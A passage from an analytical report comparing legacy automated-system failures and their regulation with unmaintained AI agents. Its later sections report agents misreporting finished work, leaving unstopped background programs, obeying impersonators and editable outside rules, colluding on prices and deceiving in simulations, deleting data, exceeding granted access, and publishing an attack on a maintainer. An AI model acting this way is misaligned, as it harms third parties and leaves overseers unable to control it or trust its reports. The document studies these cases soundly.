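| Limits before an order goes out | Reject orders beyond capital, price or size limits, and apparent duplicates | Block orders beyond price, value and volume limits, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeats | Had limits, but they did not block the router's orders |
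| Halting | No explicit requirement | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once and to shut an algorithm down | Had no procedure for halting the router |
| Testing | No explicit requirement | Test before launch and before any substantial update, and stress-test every year | Had not retested Power Peg since moving its counter |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Yearly self-assessment and validation report | Held reviews, but they overlooked a router malfunction |
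| Senior approval | Chief executive certifies the controls every year | A designated person authorises each launch, and senior management approves the yearly report | Chief executive signed a faulty certificate |

The limit on repeats comes closest to what Knight needed. After a strategy has executed a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated staff member switches it back on. Another article requires firms to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. This would have helped the staff trying to explain the position in the 33 Account.

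The EU's "kill functionality" cancels orders that have not yet been executed. It could not have reversed Knight's 4 million trades, and a router that was still running would have kept sending new orders. This is why it matters that the EU separately requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

Alerts have a similar limitation. The rules require monitoring systems to alert staff within five seconds of an event. At Knight's average rate, SMARS would have made about 7,500 more trades in that time and lost about $850,000. An alert could have kept the loss near that amount, a small part of the eventual total, but only if someone had then stopped the router promptly.

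The testing requirements might not have caught Knight's mistake either. Firms must test in an environment separate from live trading, and Knight's new code would probably have passed such a test. It worked properly on seven live servers, and the fault was that one other server did not have it. None of the articles on testing and launching algorithms requires firms to delete code they have stopped using, so a firm in 2012 could have followed them and still had Power Peg on its servers.

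Stress tests must use twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Whether doubling is enough depends on the business. An American state that had tested its unemployment system at double the usual peak would have learned little about how the system would handle the surge in claims in April 2020.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

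The most relevant evidence on compliance is the *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator. The review examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate limits on orders before they reached the market. At many of them, an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm's own servers, whereas Knight's position limits did not block orders.

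Most of the ten firms also kept complete inventories of their algorithms, and many of these inventories showed who owned each algorithm and who could operate it. Firms launched algorithms slowly, with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. Many reviewed an established algorithm as thoroughly as a new one when they used it in a new market, which is sensible given Lehman's argument that old assumptions fail in new surroundings.

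The weaknesses were mostly in the organisation around the controls. Some firms had out-of-date policies or unclear procedures for testing and launching algorithms. Others had not written down what counted as a material change, which decides whether an algorithm gets retested. In some cases nobody had documented who was responsible for the limits. Some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders, and some firms that used other companies' algorithms poorly understood how those companies had developed them.

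The review offers encouraging evidence that firms have such limits, but weaker evidence that the limits prevent losses. The FCA relied on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings. It did not publish how many bad orders the limits had blocked, or compare these firms with others that had weaker controls. The sample of ten firms is also small, and readers cannot tell how common a weakness was from words like "some" and "many".

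The FCA's follow-up was light. Its reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), disclosed that it had asked two firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that they will make the required improvements. The FCA had sent firms no further data requests since the review. This could mean that it found few serious problems, but it doesn't show whether the firms fixed the ones it did find.

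The EU evidence is less favourable. In 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators checked pre-trade controls across the EU, following a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such controls but that their practices were "not always robust". In its announcement of the briefing, ESMA (2026) also listed pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing as areas where national supervisors had taken different approaches.

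The briefing, which is not binding, distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader but can be overridden, from hard blocks, which stop the order. Traders must not be able to get around a hard block, for example by cutting a large order into smaller ones. ESMA does not count a limit as a hard block if the trading desk can release a blocked order by itself. EU firms must have hard blocks, while soft blocks are optional but strongly recommended. The limit on Knight's 33 Account gave no warning, so it would not qualify even as a soft block.

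ESMA also warned that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Knight moved a counter in 2005, and the result shows that a single small change can have the same effect. ESMA suggested retesting after changes to an algorithm's decision rules, risk limits or outside data, and after retraining a machine-learning component. It made clear that software which splits up orders counts as an algorithm under the rules, so a firm could not exempt a router like SMARS by arguing that it only passes on customers' decisions.

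Failures have continued despite the rules. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* on 3 November that the FCA had told wholesale banks to strengthen their data management, trading controls and resilience. The FCA had identified failures that left gaps in monitoring undetected and gave banks unintended trading positions. Knight also had an unintended position and inadequate monitoring. The warning does not contradict the FCA's earlier finding about the ten trading firms, because the banks are a different group.

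US regulators have also taken enforcement action over models used to choose investments. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced settled charges against Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, for failing to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in its investment models. The charges also covered compliance and supervision failures, and a separate breach of the rule that protects whistleblowers. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties and had already repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. The penalties were more than seven times Knight's, but Two Sigma's case concerned an investment adviser's duty to its clients, while Knight's concerned the market access rule.

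In September 2025 the SEC charged Jian Wu, who had developed models at Two Sigma, with exploiting the vulnerabilities to manipulate those models and earn millions of dollars in extra pay (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). These are allegations, unlike the settled charges against the firm. As in Florida's benefits system, people knew about a fault and the organisation did not deal with it adequately. A manipulated model can produce trades of ordinary size and price, which pre-trade limits would let through, just as a spending cap on an AI agent would let through a series of small but improper payments. A more direct safeguard here would be a record of every change, naming who made it and who approved it. The EU rules require such a record for material changes to trading software.

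## Why some automated systems are withdrawn and others are not

Knight Capital had every reason to stop its faulty router, because it was losing the firm's own money. Robodebt harmed other people, and it lasted four years. One case is not enough to establish what usually makes an organisation give up a system that harms outsiders, so researchers have collected dozens of withdrawals and looked for common causes.

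### From discovery to withdrawal

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against automated systems such as chatbots, benefit formulas and police software. The researchers took cases from earlier research, three databases of AI incidents, and conversations with academics and activists, then searched for more outside the US and Europe. They kept cases that covered different fields and had enough public records for a timeline. By the time they wrote, 24 of the 40 systems were out of use in at least one place. Because of how they chose the cases, this share should not be read as a success rate.

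The study defines abandonment as a decision by people with authority over a system to stop developing, deploying or using it because of its actual or potential harms. This definition excludes a firm that drops a tool to save money. It also excludes a firm that forgets about an AI agent and leaves it running, although in everyday language that firm has abandoned the agent.

Johnson and colleagues divide withdrawal into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The phases can overlap, repeat or be missing. Pittsburgh's predictive policing pilot went through most of them. The city started the pilot with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in February 2017 without telling the public, who found out from a research paper 20 months later (discovery). Students at the university requested public records and learned that nobody had meaningfully consulted the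 neighbourhoods involved (diagnosis). In June 2020 they held online teach-ins and gathered 3,600 signatures (dissemination). The city replied that the pilot had ended (dialogue), and in September the council banned predictive policing (decision). The last phase, death, covers what happens afterwards, including any attempt to compensate people.

The National Eating Disorder Association, an American charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa much faster. Tessa had been running for over a year when an activist posted screenshots of it giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder. An executive accused her of lying, but the post spread widely and the charity announced Tessa's shutdown two days later.

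Publicity does not always get a system withdrawn. Jordan's government uses an algorithm to decide which poor families receive cash. After complaints, the government stopped using it to set the size of payments but kept it for deciding who qualifies. Human Rights Watch published a critical investigation in 2023, which several large news outlets covered, but the algorithm was still in use when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

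Owners ended most of the abandoned systems by choice, though often under pressure. Oregon's child welfare agency halted a risk-scoring tool two weeks after an Associated Press story about it, and after a US senator had asked the agency about racial bias. When an owner refused to end a system, critics needed a court or a new law. Every case that depended on courts or regulators enforcing existing law took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours, plus more than $40,000 on experts, to win a settlement.

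Johnson and colleagues also found that chatbots and other stand-alone products were easier to drop than systems built into an organisation's work. When courts ruled against algorithms that allocated home care, officials had to quickly find another way to assess people, for instance by training human assessors.

### Counting the reasons

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identifies 61 government systems that officials had paused or cancelled. The researchers, from the Data Justice Lab, asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news reports and official documents until September 2020. They found 33 cases in North America, 11 in continental Europe, 10 in the UK and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. About half concerned policing and justice, partly because 16 government agencies had given up facial recognition.

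They then counted the factors behind each decision. A system could have several, and the average was about 2.4.

| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
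| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

Officials' own doubts have the highest count in the table, but the count does not show whether officials began to doubt a system before or after journalists did. Almost every critical review by a government body came with critical press coverage, so the count alone does not establish that internal review works well.

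Of the 19 cases that Redden and colleagues counted as legal action, nine were city councils passing bans and only ten were court challenges. Eight of the challenges succeeded, one was undecided, and in the other, officials dropped the system before a judge could review it.

The stage a system had reached mattered. Officials stopped 12 of the 61 during development or after a pilot. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, tested predictive policing software for four years, invited an independent review, and decided against it. Officials banned another 18 in advance, though some police forces may already have tried the technology. The remaining 31 were already in use. Critical media coverage contributed to 17 of those cancellations, and a government review or legal challenge contributed to 18.

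Internal review thus seems to work better before an organisation depends on a system. This fits what Johnson and colleagues found about home care, although neither study measured how much harder it is to cancel a system late.

### What happens without a scandal

A newer and larger collection of cases points to the same outside forces. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 systems that their owners had abandoned, 85% of them after deployment. Ethical concerns contributed to about 90% of these decisions, feedback or protest from outsiders to about half, and legal concerns to about 40%. Lack of money or expertise was a factor in only four cases.

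Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who build or manage AI systems, and their answers were very different. Respondents described 12 abandoned projects, most of which had never reached users. Technical or data problems contributed to the abandonment of 11 projects, a lack of resources to six, ethical concerns to three and legal concerns to one. Most respondents knew of no set process for deciding whether to stop a project. Respondents also described five projects that their organisations continued but that they thought should have ended.

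The survey had only 28 usable responses, from volunteers recruited through professional networks. Still, the contrast is plausible, because journalists rarely hear about a project that fails for lack of data, and a firm that drops a tool over its cost has no reason to announce it.

The US government's inventory of its AI uses gives a better idea of how many withdrawals go unreported. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted about 3,600 uses, of which roughly 9%, or just over 300, were retired. The Department of Veterans Affairs alone listed 72 retired uses, according to Nextgov's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). That is more than Redden and colleagues found across all the countries they studied. The comparison is loose because the inventory includes pilots and projects that never launched, but unreported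 withdrawals are clearly common.

The same government has tried to force its own agencies to decide whether to fix or stop their systems. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring "high-impact" uses, those that serve as a principal basis for important decisions, up to minimum standards for managing risk, or else stop them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that some agencies met the deadline and a handful were still working on it. Others removed the high-impact label from some uses, which exempted them from the requirement. The label may have been wrong in some cases, but an agency that classifies its own systems can avoid the requirement by changing the label.

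The Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, months late, and had ended some uses by then (FedScoop (2026)). The deadline may have helped end those uses without a lawsuit or a scandal, though the department could have ended them for other reasons.

### The systems missing from the collections

All three studies depend on public attention to find cases, so they make outside pressure look more necessary than it is. Johnson and colleagues looked for campaigns, so every system in their sample had critics. The incident database used by Chappidi and Singh relies on public reports. If a city switches off a useless parking algorithm and no newspaper reports it, the case is unlikely to appear in any of the collections.

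Both studies also leave out harmful systems that are still running unnoticed, and this omission matters more for unmaintained systems. Redden and colleagues included only cancelled systems, so they could not compare them with similar ones that survived. Johnson and colleagues included survivors, but only those somebody had already campaigned against. Neither study provides a way to estimate how many harmful systems remain undiscovered.

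Official inventories could fill part of the gap if their records were better. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to list a retired AI use for one year, after which they may leave it out. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that some agencies did not give their uses the unique identifiers needed to follow them from year to year, and that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about risk.

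### Cancelled but not retired

Cancelling a system means deciding to stop using it or paying for it. A cancelled system is not retired while its code or credentials remain, as Power Peg's code did at Knight. OMB applies "retired" more loosely to any use an agency has discontinued, so its figures do not show how many systems agencies have dismantled.

The collections have the same problem. Redden and colleagues list MiDAS as stopped in 2015, but Michigan had switched off only the automatic fraud findings and was still using the rest of the software years later. Johnson and colleagues count PredPol, a predictive policing product, as abandoned because some police departments dropped it, but dozens of American cities still had contracts for it. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using it, the company renamed itself Geolitica, and in 2023 another firm, SoundThinking, bought some of its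 technology.

In Grass Valley, California, an automated process restored a system that the city had already removed. The police chief announced in August 2026 that the city would stop using Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras, and police took them down. CBS News' *Grass Valley police remove Flock cameras again after unexpected reinstallations* reports that Flock had not finished recording the cancellation, so its maintenance software treated the missing cameras as broken and ordered replacements. A crew began installing them, residents alerted the police, and officers disconnected at least two.

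This explanation comes from Flock, which had an interest in presenting the episode as a mistake. The police had sent termination notices by email and certified mail but had received no reply. If the explanation is right, the maintenance software worked normally but used an outdated customer list. Cancelling the contract was not enough, because another system was still set to keep the cameras working.

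Evanston, Illinois, had similar trouble. According to The Record, officials there asked Flock to turn off its cameras, the company reportedly reinstalled some later, and officials eventually covered them with plastic bags.

A vendor may also keep a cancelled service running on purpose. SoundThinking sells ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect gunfire and alert police. New Bedford, Massachusetts, concluded that the system was inaccurate and decided not to renew its contract, which ended on 30 June 2026. The New Bedford Light found that officers were still receiving alerts more than a month later and responded to at least one of them. The police department said the company had continued the service while the two sides discussed a new arrangement.

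San Diego's contract with ShotSpotter lapsed in September 2021. Emails obtained by South Side Weekly and WIRED show that the city's police requested and received details of a shooting from the company the following month. A company email from late 2022 described a few hundred sensors there as still active. The police department denied this and said the equipment had been switched off since September 2021.

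An automated system's decisions usually stand even after the software is gone. In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, the owner did not review a deployed system's past decisions. For example, as far as the researchers could tell, nobody reconsidered the job applicants whom a discarded screening tool had rejected. Britain's exam boards were an exception. After protests in 2020, they withdrew all the A-level grades that an algorithm had assigned and replaced them with teachers' assessments.

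Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that a withdrawn system can also leave behind altered routines, weakened skills and risk scores that staff continue to treat as facts. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. One of Frimpong's two main examples is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men. Frimpong acknowledges that no independent account shows how the tool affected the company's later hiring.

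### When nobody knows there is anything to complain about

Outside pressure begins when someone notices a harm and connects it to a system. Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Tessa's users knew they were talking to a chatbot and could photograph its answers, whereas people in Pittsburgh did not know about the pilot there for 20 months and so could not object to it.

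An AI agent that works through an employee's account could stay hidden for longer. Suppose a company's purchasing agent rejects bids from any supplier less than three years old, and the company later drops that rule without updating the agent's instructions. New suppliers will keep getting polite refusals from what looks like an ordinary email address. They have no reason to suspect an outdated rule, so they are unlikely to complain, and a journalist or court would have nothing to examine.

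Other agents may do harm that is spread too thinly for anyone to pursue. An agent that sends thousands of pointless requests a day to a free public database slows it slightly for everybody, but no user loses enough to sue or even to work out the cause. The database's operator might block the agent, which would protect the database but leave the agent running.

In Grass Valley, residents could see a crew putting cameras back on poles. If a scheduled task restarted a cancelled agent, the public would not see it happen, and someone inside the company would have to look for it.

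## What has been observed of AI agents left to run

Unattended agents are hard to study because a study requires someone to monitor them. The most reliable evidence comes from experiments in which researchers ran agents on real machines or in simulated businesses and recorded what they did. Incidents provide evidence of harm to real people, but outsiders often can't tell how much a human was involved. Surveys and interviews cover more organisations, but they mostly record opinions, and many of their sponsors sell a remedy for the problems reported.

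### Six agents with their own machines

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 experiment with six agents running on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to files, tools, messaging and a scheduler. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with email, permanent storage and access to a Discord chat server. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change or revoke its permissions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them fail.

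An OpenClaw agent can act without receiving a message. By default, a "heartbeat" prompts it every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. It can also schedule tasks, called cron jobs, to run at set times. Either could keep an agent working long after its owner had lost interest. But the agents observed rarely used them unless told to. They kept asking for instructions, and one, called Ash, did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. Humans started most of what the agents did, and many cron jobs failed to run until a software update on 10 February.

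The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how an agent would behave if no one contacted it for a month. It provides better evidence of what agents leave running after a brief request and of whom they obey. It does not provide a failure rate, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not record every failed attack. They had also ignored OpenClaw's advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent.

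### Small requests that never finished

One owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. The agent answered the same emails repeatedly because nobody had specified when it should stop. The owner spent several days correcting the instruction, first asking the agent to devise a way of tracking its replies and eventually limiting it to unread messages.

The researchers then tried to cause endless loops on purpose. When one of them asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, it watched for about three minutes and stopped, as it should have. They next asked it to write the time into a file and monitor whether the file went out of date. Ash wrote two background programs with no stopping condition, announced that the setup was complete, and moved on. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly answered that the programs would waste resources and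 be hard to stop later, but it left the first two running and offered to build a larger version.

In another test, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages. The agents did so for about an hour, then ended the scheduled tasks behind the exchange without being told to. Flux had also created a cron job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

Unlike Knight Capital's Power Peg, which had lost the counter that was meant to stop it, Ash's two programs never had one. Ash's programs did little harm because they only updated and read a small file, but an owner who read the conversation would have seen a finished task and had no reason to look for anything still running.

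Agents' own reports can also be wrong. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. With her approval, it wiped its local email setup instead and claimed that the secret was gone. The owner could still see the email in the online mailbox, and had to reinstall the software by hand.

Owners can also mistake an agent that somebody is using for a runaway. Before the loop tests, the owner of Ash and Flux saw them replying to each other, panicked and took Flux down. A user had been prompting them every few messages, but the owner couldn't tell this even with the whole conversation on the screen.

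### Whose orders the agents followed

An accountable owner is of limited use if the agent takes orders from other people. Ash gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its owner but claimed to be in a hurry, and then gave him the full text of nine of them. Another researcher changed her Discord display name to match the owner's. Ash checked the account's permanent ID and refused to cooperate. But the same trick worked in a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier exchange, and she got it to delete its memory and configuration files, change its name and reassign administrative access.

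Two other agents, Doug and Mira, rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. But their check was weak because they asked that same Discord account to confirm its identity.

A real owner who was paying attention could undo a lot of damage, but an orphaned agent has no such owner. One researcher used guilt to pressure the agent Ash into giving up more and more, until it agreed to leave the chat server. It kept to this for over an hour, but when its owner told it that the server belonged to Ash, it immediately agreed to stay.

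People other than an agent's owner could also change its rules without touching its settings. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" in an online document that he could edit, and Ash saved the link in its memory file. He later added new rules, and when he reminded Ash to follow the document, it tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server. Ash refused about half the time at first, but gave in each time after he reworded the rules. The link in Ash's memory file stayed the same, so inspecting the file alone would not have revealed the new rules.

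### A simulated year in business

Simulations can cover much longer periods. In Vending-Bench, created by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. The Decoder reported that every model in the original test had some runs that went off course. For example, an agent would wrongly believe that a delivery had arrived, then get stuck in a loop or give up, and it rarely recovered.

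The current version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, far more than the best models. In August 2026 Andon Labs published a test in which three recent models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The human estimate was not based on this competitive setup, so it can't be fairly compared with that result.

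The recent problems are different. In the August test, the models began to coordinate their prices once they learned that their machines would compete. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Andon Labs had previously found deceptive behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and that testers found no deception. Opus 4.8 also made less money. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models' behaviour. A company that replaces its agent's model with a newer one therefore can't assume that the agent will behave better.

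This misconduct seems to be a response to competition and the goal of making money. It is not evidence that agents get worse the longer they run without supervision. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), built at Princeton University, is a better test of that because it uses a business whose surroundings keep changing.

In CEO-Bench, an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising and funding research, and the simulation ends early if the money runs out. Each simulated customer has a minimum quality they will accept at a given price. The agent can't see this minimum, and competitors regularly raise it. An unchanged product can therefore lose its customers over time, much as Lehman's first law predicts for real software.

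Most models went bankrupt. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above $1 million, even in the best of their three runs, and all of them did worse than a conventional program following fixed rules. Chen and colleagues designed the simulated world, so their program may have benefited from knowledge the agents lacked. Still, the result is a reason not to assume an agent will cope with change better than conventional software.

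The models failed in different ways. Fable 5 kept adjusting its strategy until late in the simulation. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and attracted more customers than Fable 5, but it became more passive once it had built up cash, and it had lost all its customers partway through the simulation. If this happened in the run that ended above $1 million, an owner who looked only at the bank balance would have thought the company was fine. Good monthly figures had been just as misleading about America's COBOL benefit systems.

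### Drift in longer deployments

An agent's past conversations can also pull it away from its goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that many agents are vulnerable to pressure from the material that builds up during a long task. Most tested models performed extremely well on tests with a single exchange, so a company that ran only such tests might miss the problem. Small changes to the standing instructions also consistently changed behaviour.

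*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases of failure in people's dealings with agents and counts 56 as gradual drift of this kind. In one, an agent based on Claude ran an office vending business for three weeks. Its customers repeatedly talked it into lower prices and free goods. Eventually it set prices to zero and bought a live fish, and the business went broke. The customers' close attention to the agent caused the problem, but someone who checked the accounts every few days could have stepped in well before the money ran out.

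In another 28 cases, agents used access that people had given them earlier for activities beyond its original purpose. This resembles what happens when nobody updates a system's permissions. The counts include only failures that somebody noticed and recorded, so they do not measure how often agents drift or overstep.

Most real deployments with published records are short or have people close by. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a single agent that was deployed for 23 days and operated on 19 of them. Its developers argued that nobody should trust a long-lived agent whose decisions can't be reconstructed afterwards. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines whose agents made all the business decisions, but its staff helped with ordering and restocking when an agent asked (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). The company has since moved on to cafes, stores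 and radio stations, according to its co-founder's talk *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026).

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the popular Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project wanted contributions from people. The agent researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the post to 11 February.

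Shambaugh investigated in blog posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Public records of the agent's activity showed that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh saw this as good evidence that it was acting autonomously. The pattern makes it unlikely that a person was typing everything, but it doesn't rule out a single instruction to retaliate. Nobody had claimed the agent yet, so Shambaugh asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs.

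The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* quotes the operator's statement, which is the main evidence of how the agent was supervised. The operator called the project a kind of social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent was to find bugs, submit fixes, schedule nearly all of its own reminders, and keep a blog so that the operator could follow its work. The operator's messages were five to ten words long. The operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent mentioned a comment on its code.

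By this account, the operator did not order the attack or read it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional" and kept it running. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's account on the code-hosting site GitHub then became inactive.

If the statement is true, MJ Rathbun's operator could stop it, heard about the complaints, and let it carry on for six days, so the agent was neither orphaned nor forgotten. This is more like Robodebt, on a tiny scale, than like Power Peg. Shambaugh suspected the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. But he had no way to find the person responsible, so to him the agent might as well have been orphaned. Researchers have begun to work on tracing agents back to their owners, for instance in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026).

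The operator is anonymous and had a reason to play down any involvement. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction or approval, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human had only pretended to be an agent. These are guesses by one careful person, who was also the target. The last possibility is more plausible given an estimate from Tsinghua University, cited by Shambaugh, that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

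Nobody is sure who wrote the agent's instructions. The instruction file included the line "Don't stand down" and an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file as it learned. The operator could not say when the "Don't stand down" line had appeared. A person might have written it, or the agent might have added it after spending time on Moltbook. In older software, people usually lose track of where rules came from only after the programmers leave, but when an agent edits its own instructions, this can happen while the person who set it up is still there.

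### Agents that ran on unnoticed

The clearest account of a forgotten agent, and the least serious, is on a personal website, *Start here*. A developer describes building an agent that kept a journal, forgetting about it for weeks, and coming back to 107 entries totalling 41,000 words. Nobody has verified the story, and the developer reports no harm. The agent had kept doing what it was built to do. If its task had been to send reminders to customers, the same few weeks could have produced a lot of complaints.

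The better-known accidents with agents mostly happened while somebody was watching. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a round-up by the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes several. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, had told an OpenClaw agent to ask before acting, but her inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction and began deleting her emails. She stopped it by switching off her computer. The founder of PocketOS, a car rental software company, was monitoring a coding agent when it deleted the company's database in nine seconds. Neither accident resulted from neglect, and the second happened too quickly for anyone to intervene.

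The round-up also covers a disputed case at Amazon, where the Financial Times reported that a coding agent had caused a 13-hour disruption to a tool for tracking cloud costs. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which it said could have caused the same trouble whatever tool was being used. Even if Amazon is right, upkeep is supposed to catch wrong permissions.

### Whether organisations know which agents they run

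Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten practitioners and experts at large companies that were expanding their use of agents. Some feared agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to shut them down, but the paper describes no case of this happening. Nearly all the interviewees thought the first step was an inventory showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active.

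Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI. They thank the company's experts for sharing their experience, and it is not clear whether any of them were among the ten interviewees. The interviews are good evidence that informed people see unclear ownership as a problem, but ten is too few to show how common the problem is.

According to the interviews, an agent can also end up with more access than anyone intended, because agents in large companies usually run with the permissions of the person who created them. A healthcare practitioner pointed out that a colleague without access to patient records could get them through an agent built by someone who had access. If the creator later changes jobs, the people still using the agent may not know what it can access.

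Elsayed and Jones also report a survey of 370 executives involved in decisions about governing AI. About 80% rated automatic blocks on agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76% gave the same ratings to records of what agents had done. For human oversight of important decisions, the paper gives only the share who chose "highly critical", which was 40%. That figure leaves out everyone who answered "critical", so it does not show that executives cared less about oversight. The questions covered what executives wanted, not how many companies had an inventory or how many agents had lost their owners.

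ICAEW cites two other surveys. According to Deloitte, 85% of companies planned to use agents but only 21% had "mature governance policies" for them. In Monte Carlo's survey, 64% of business leaders and engineers said their organisations had deployed agents "before feeling fully prepared". Both sponsors stand to gain from worrying results, because Deloitte sells advice on governance and Monte Carlo sells software for monitoring data and AI systems. The wording is also loose, because a firm could have a full list of its agents and their owners and still not call its policies mature, and few people feel fully prepared for any new technology.

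The Arrakis count of idle agents is more useful than any of these surveys because it measured activity in live systems rather than opinions, although Arrakis is also a security vendor. But idle agents are different from agents that keep acting after their owners have left, and none of these sources counts the latter.

Most of the trading firms that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed had inventories of their automated trading systems, so poor records are not inevitable. Those firms work under detailed rules, and many had good commercial reasons to know what was trading with their money. Keeping such records is harder for a company whose employees can each build an agent in an afternoon.

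### Nothing yet on the scale of the older failures

None of the agents described here did damage that compares with the large failures of older software.

| Case | How long it went on | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | More than 4 years | Unlawful debts claimed from about 433,000 people |
| Australia's penalty software | 27 months | 964 people unlawfully lost payments |
| Michigan's fraud software | 22 months | About 40,000 people wrongly accused |
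| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | More than $460 million lost |
| Office vending agent | 3 weeks | One small business went broke |
| MJ Rathbun | 6 days after the attack | One person publicly attacked |
| Ash and Flux's conversation | About an hour | Wasted computing |

The comparison is uneven because the older cases are among the worst from several decades, whereas most of the agents are from 2026. Harm by agents is also recorded only if somebody notices it. Shambaugh could report MJ Rathbun because its post named him, but people harmed by a hidden agent might not know that an agent was responsible. It is therefore unclear from this evidence whether neglected agents are mostly harmless or have done harm that nobody has yet traced to them.

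Experiments will not soon settle whether legacy systems are a good precedent for unmaintained agents. Shapira and colleagues watched their agents for only two weeks. Simulations such as Vending-Bench can cover a year, but the owner never changes jobs and the law stays the same. Australia's penalty software cancelled payments unlawfully for 17 months before lawyers happened to notice. If an agent began applying an outdated rule in February 2026, when MJ Rathbun was active, and the error took as long to notice, it would be found in July 2027.

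## What keeps an AI agent running and what stops it

An error that takes 17 months to notice does 17 months of damage only if the agent runs that long, and many agents may not. The older systems mostly ran on computers their organisations controlled, so they kept running until somebody stopped them. Knight Capital's dormant code sat on the firm's own servers for nine years, and no supplier had to do anything to keep it there. A typical company agent depends on other firms for its model, the computer it runs on and much of the software it works with, and any of these firms can stop it.

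### Why old systems stayed on

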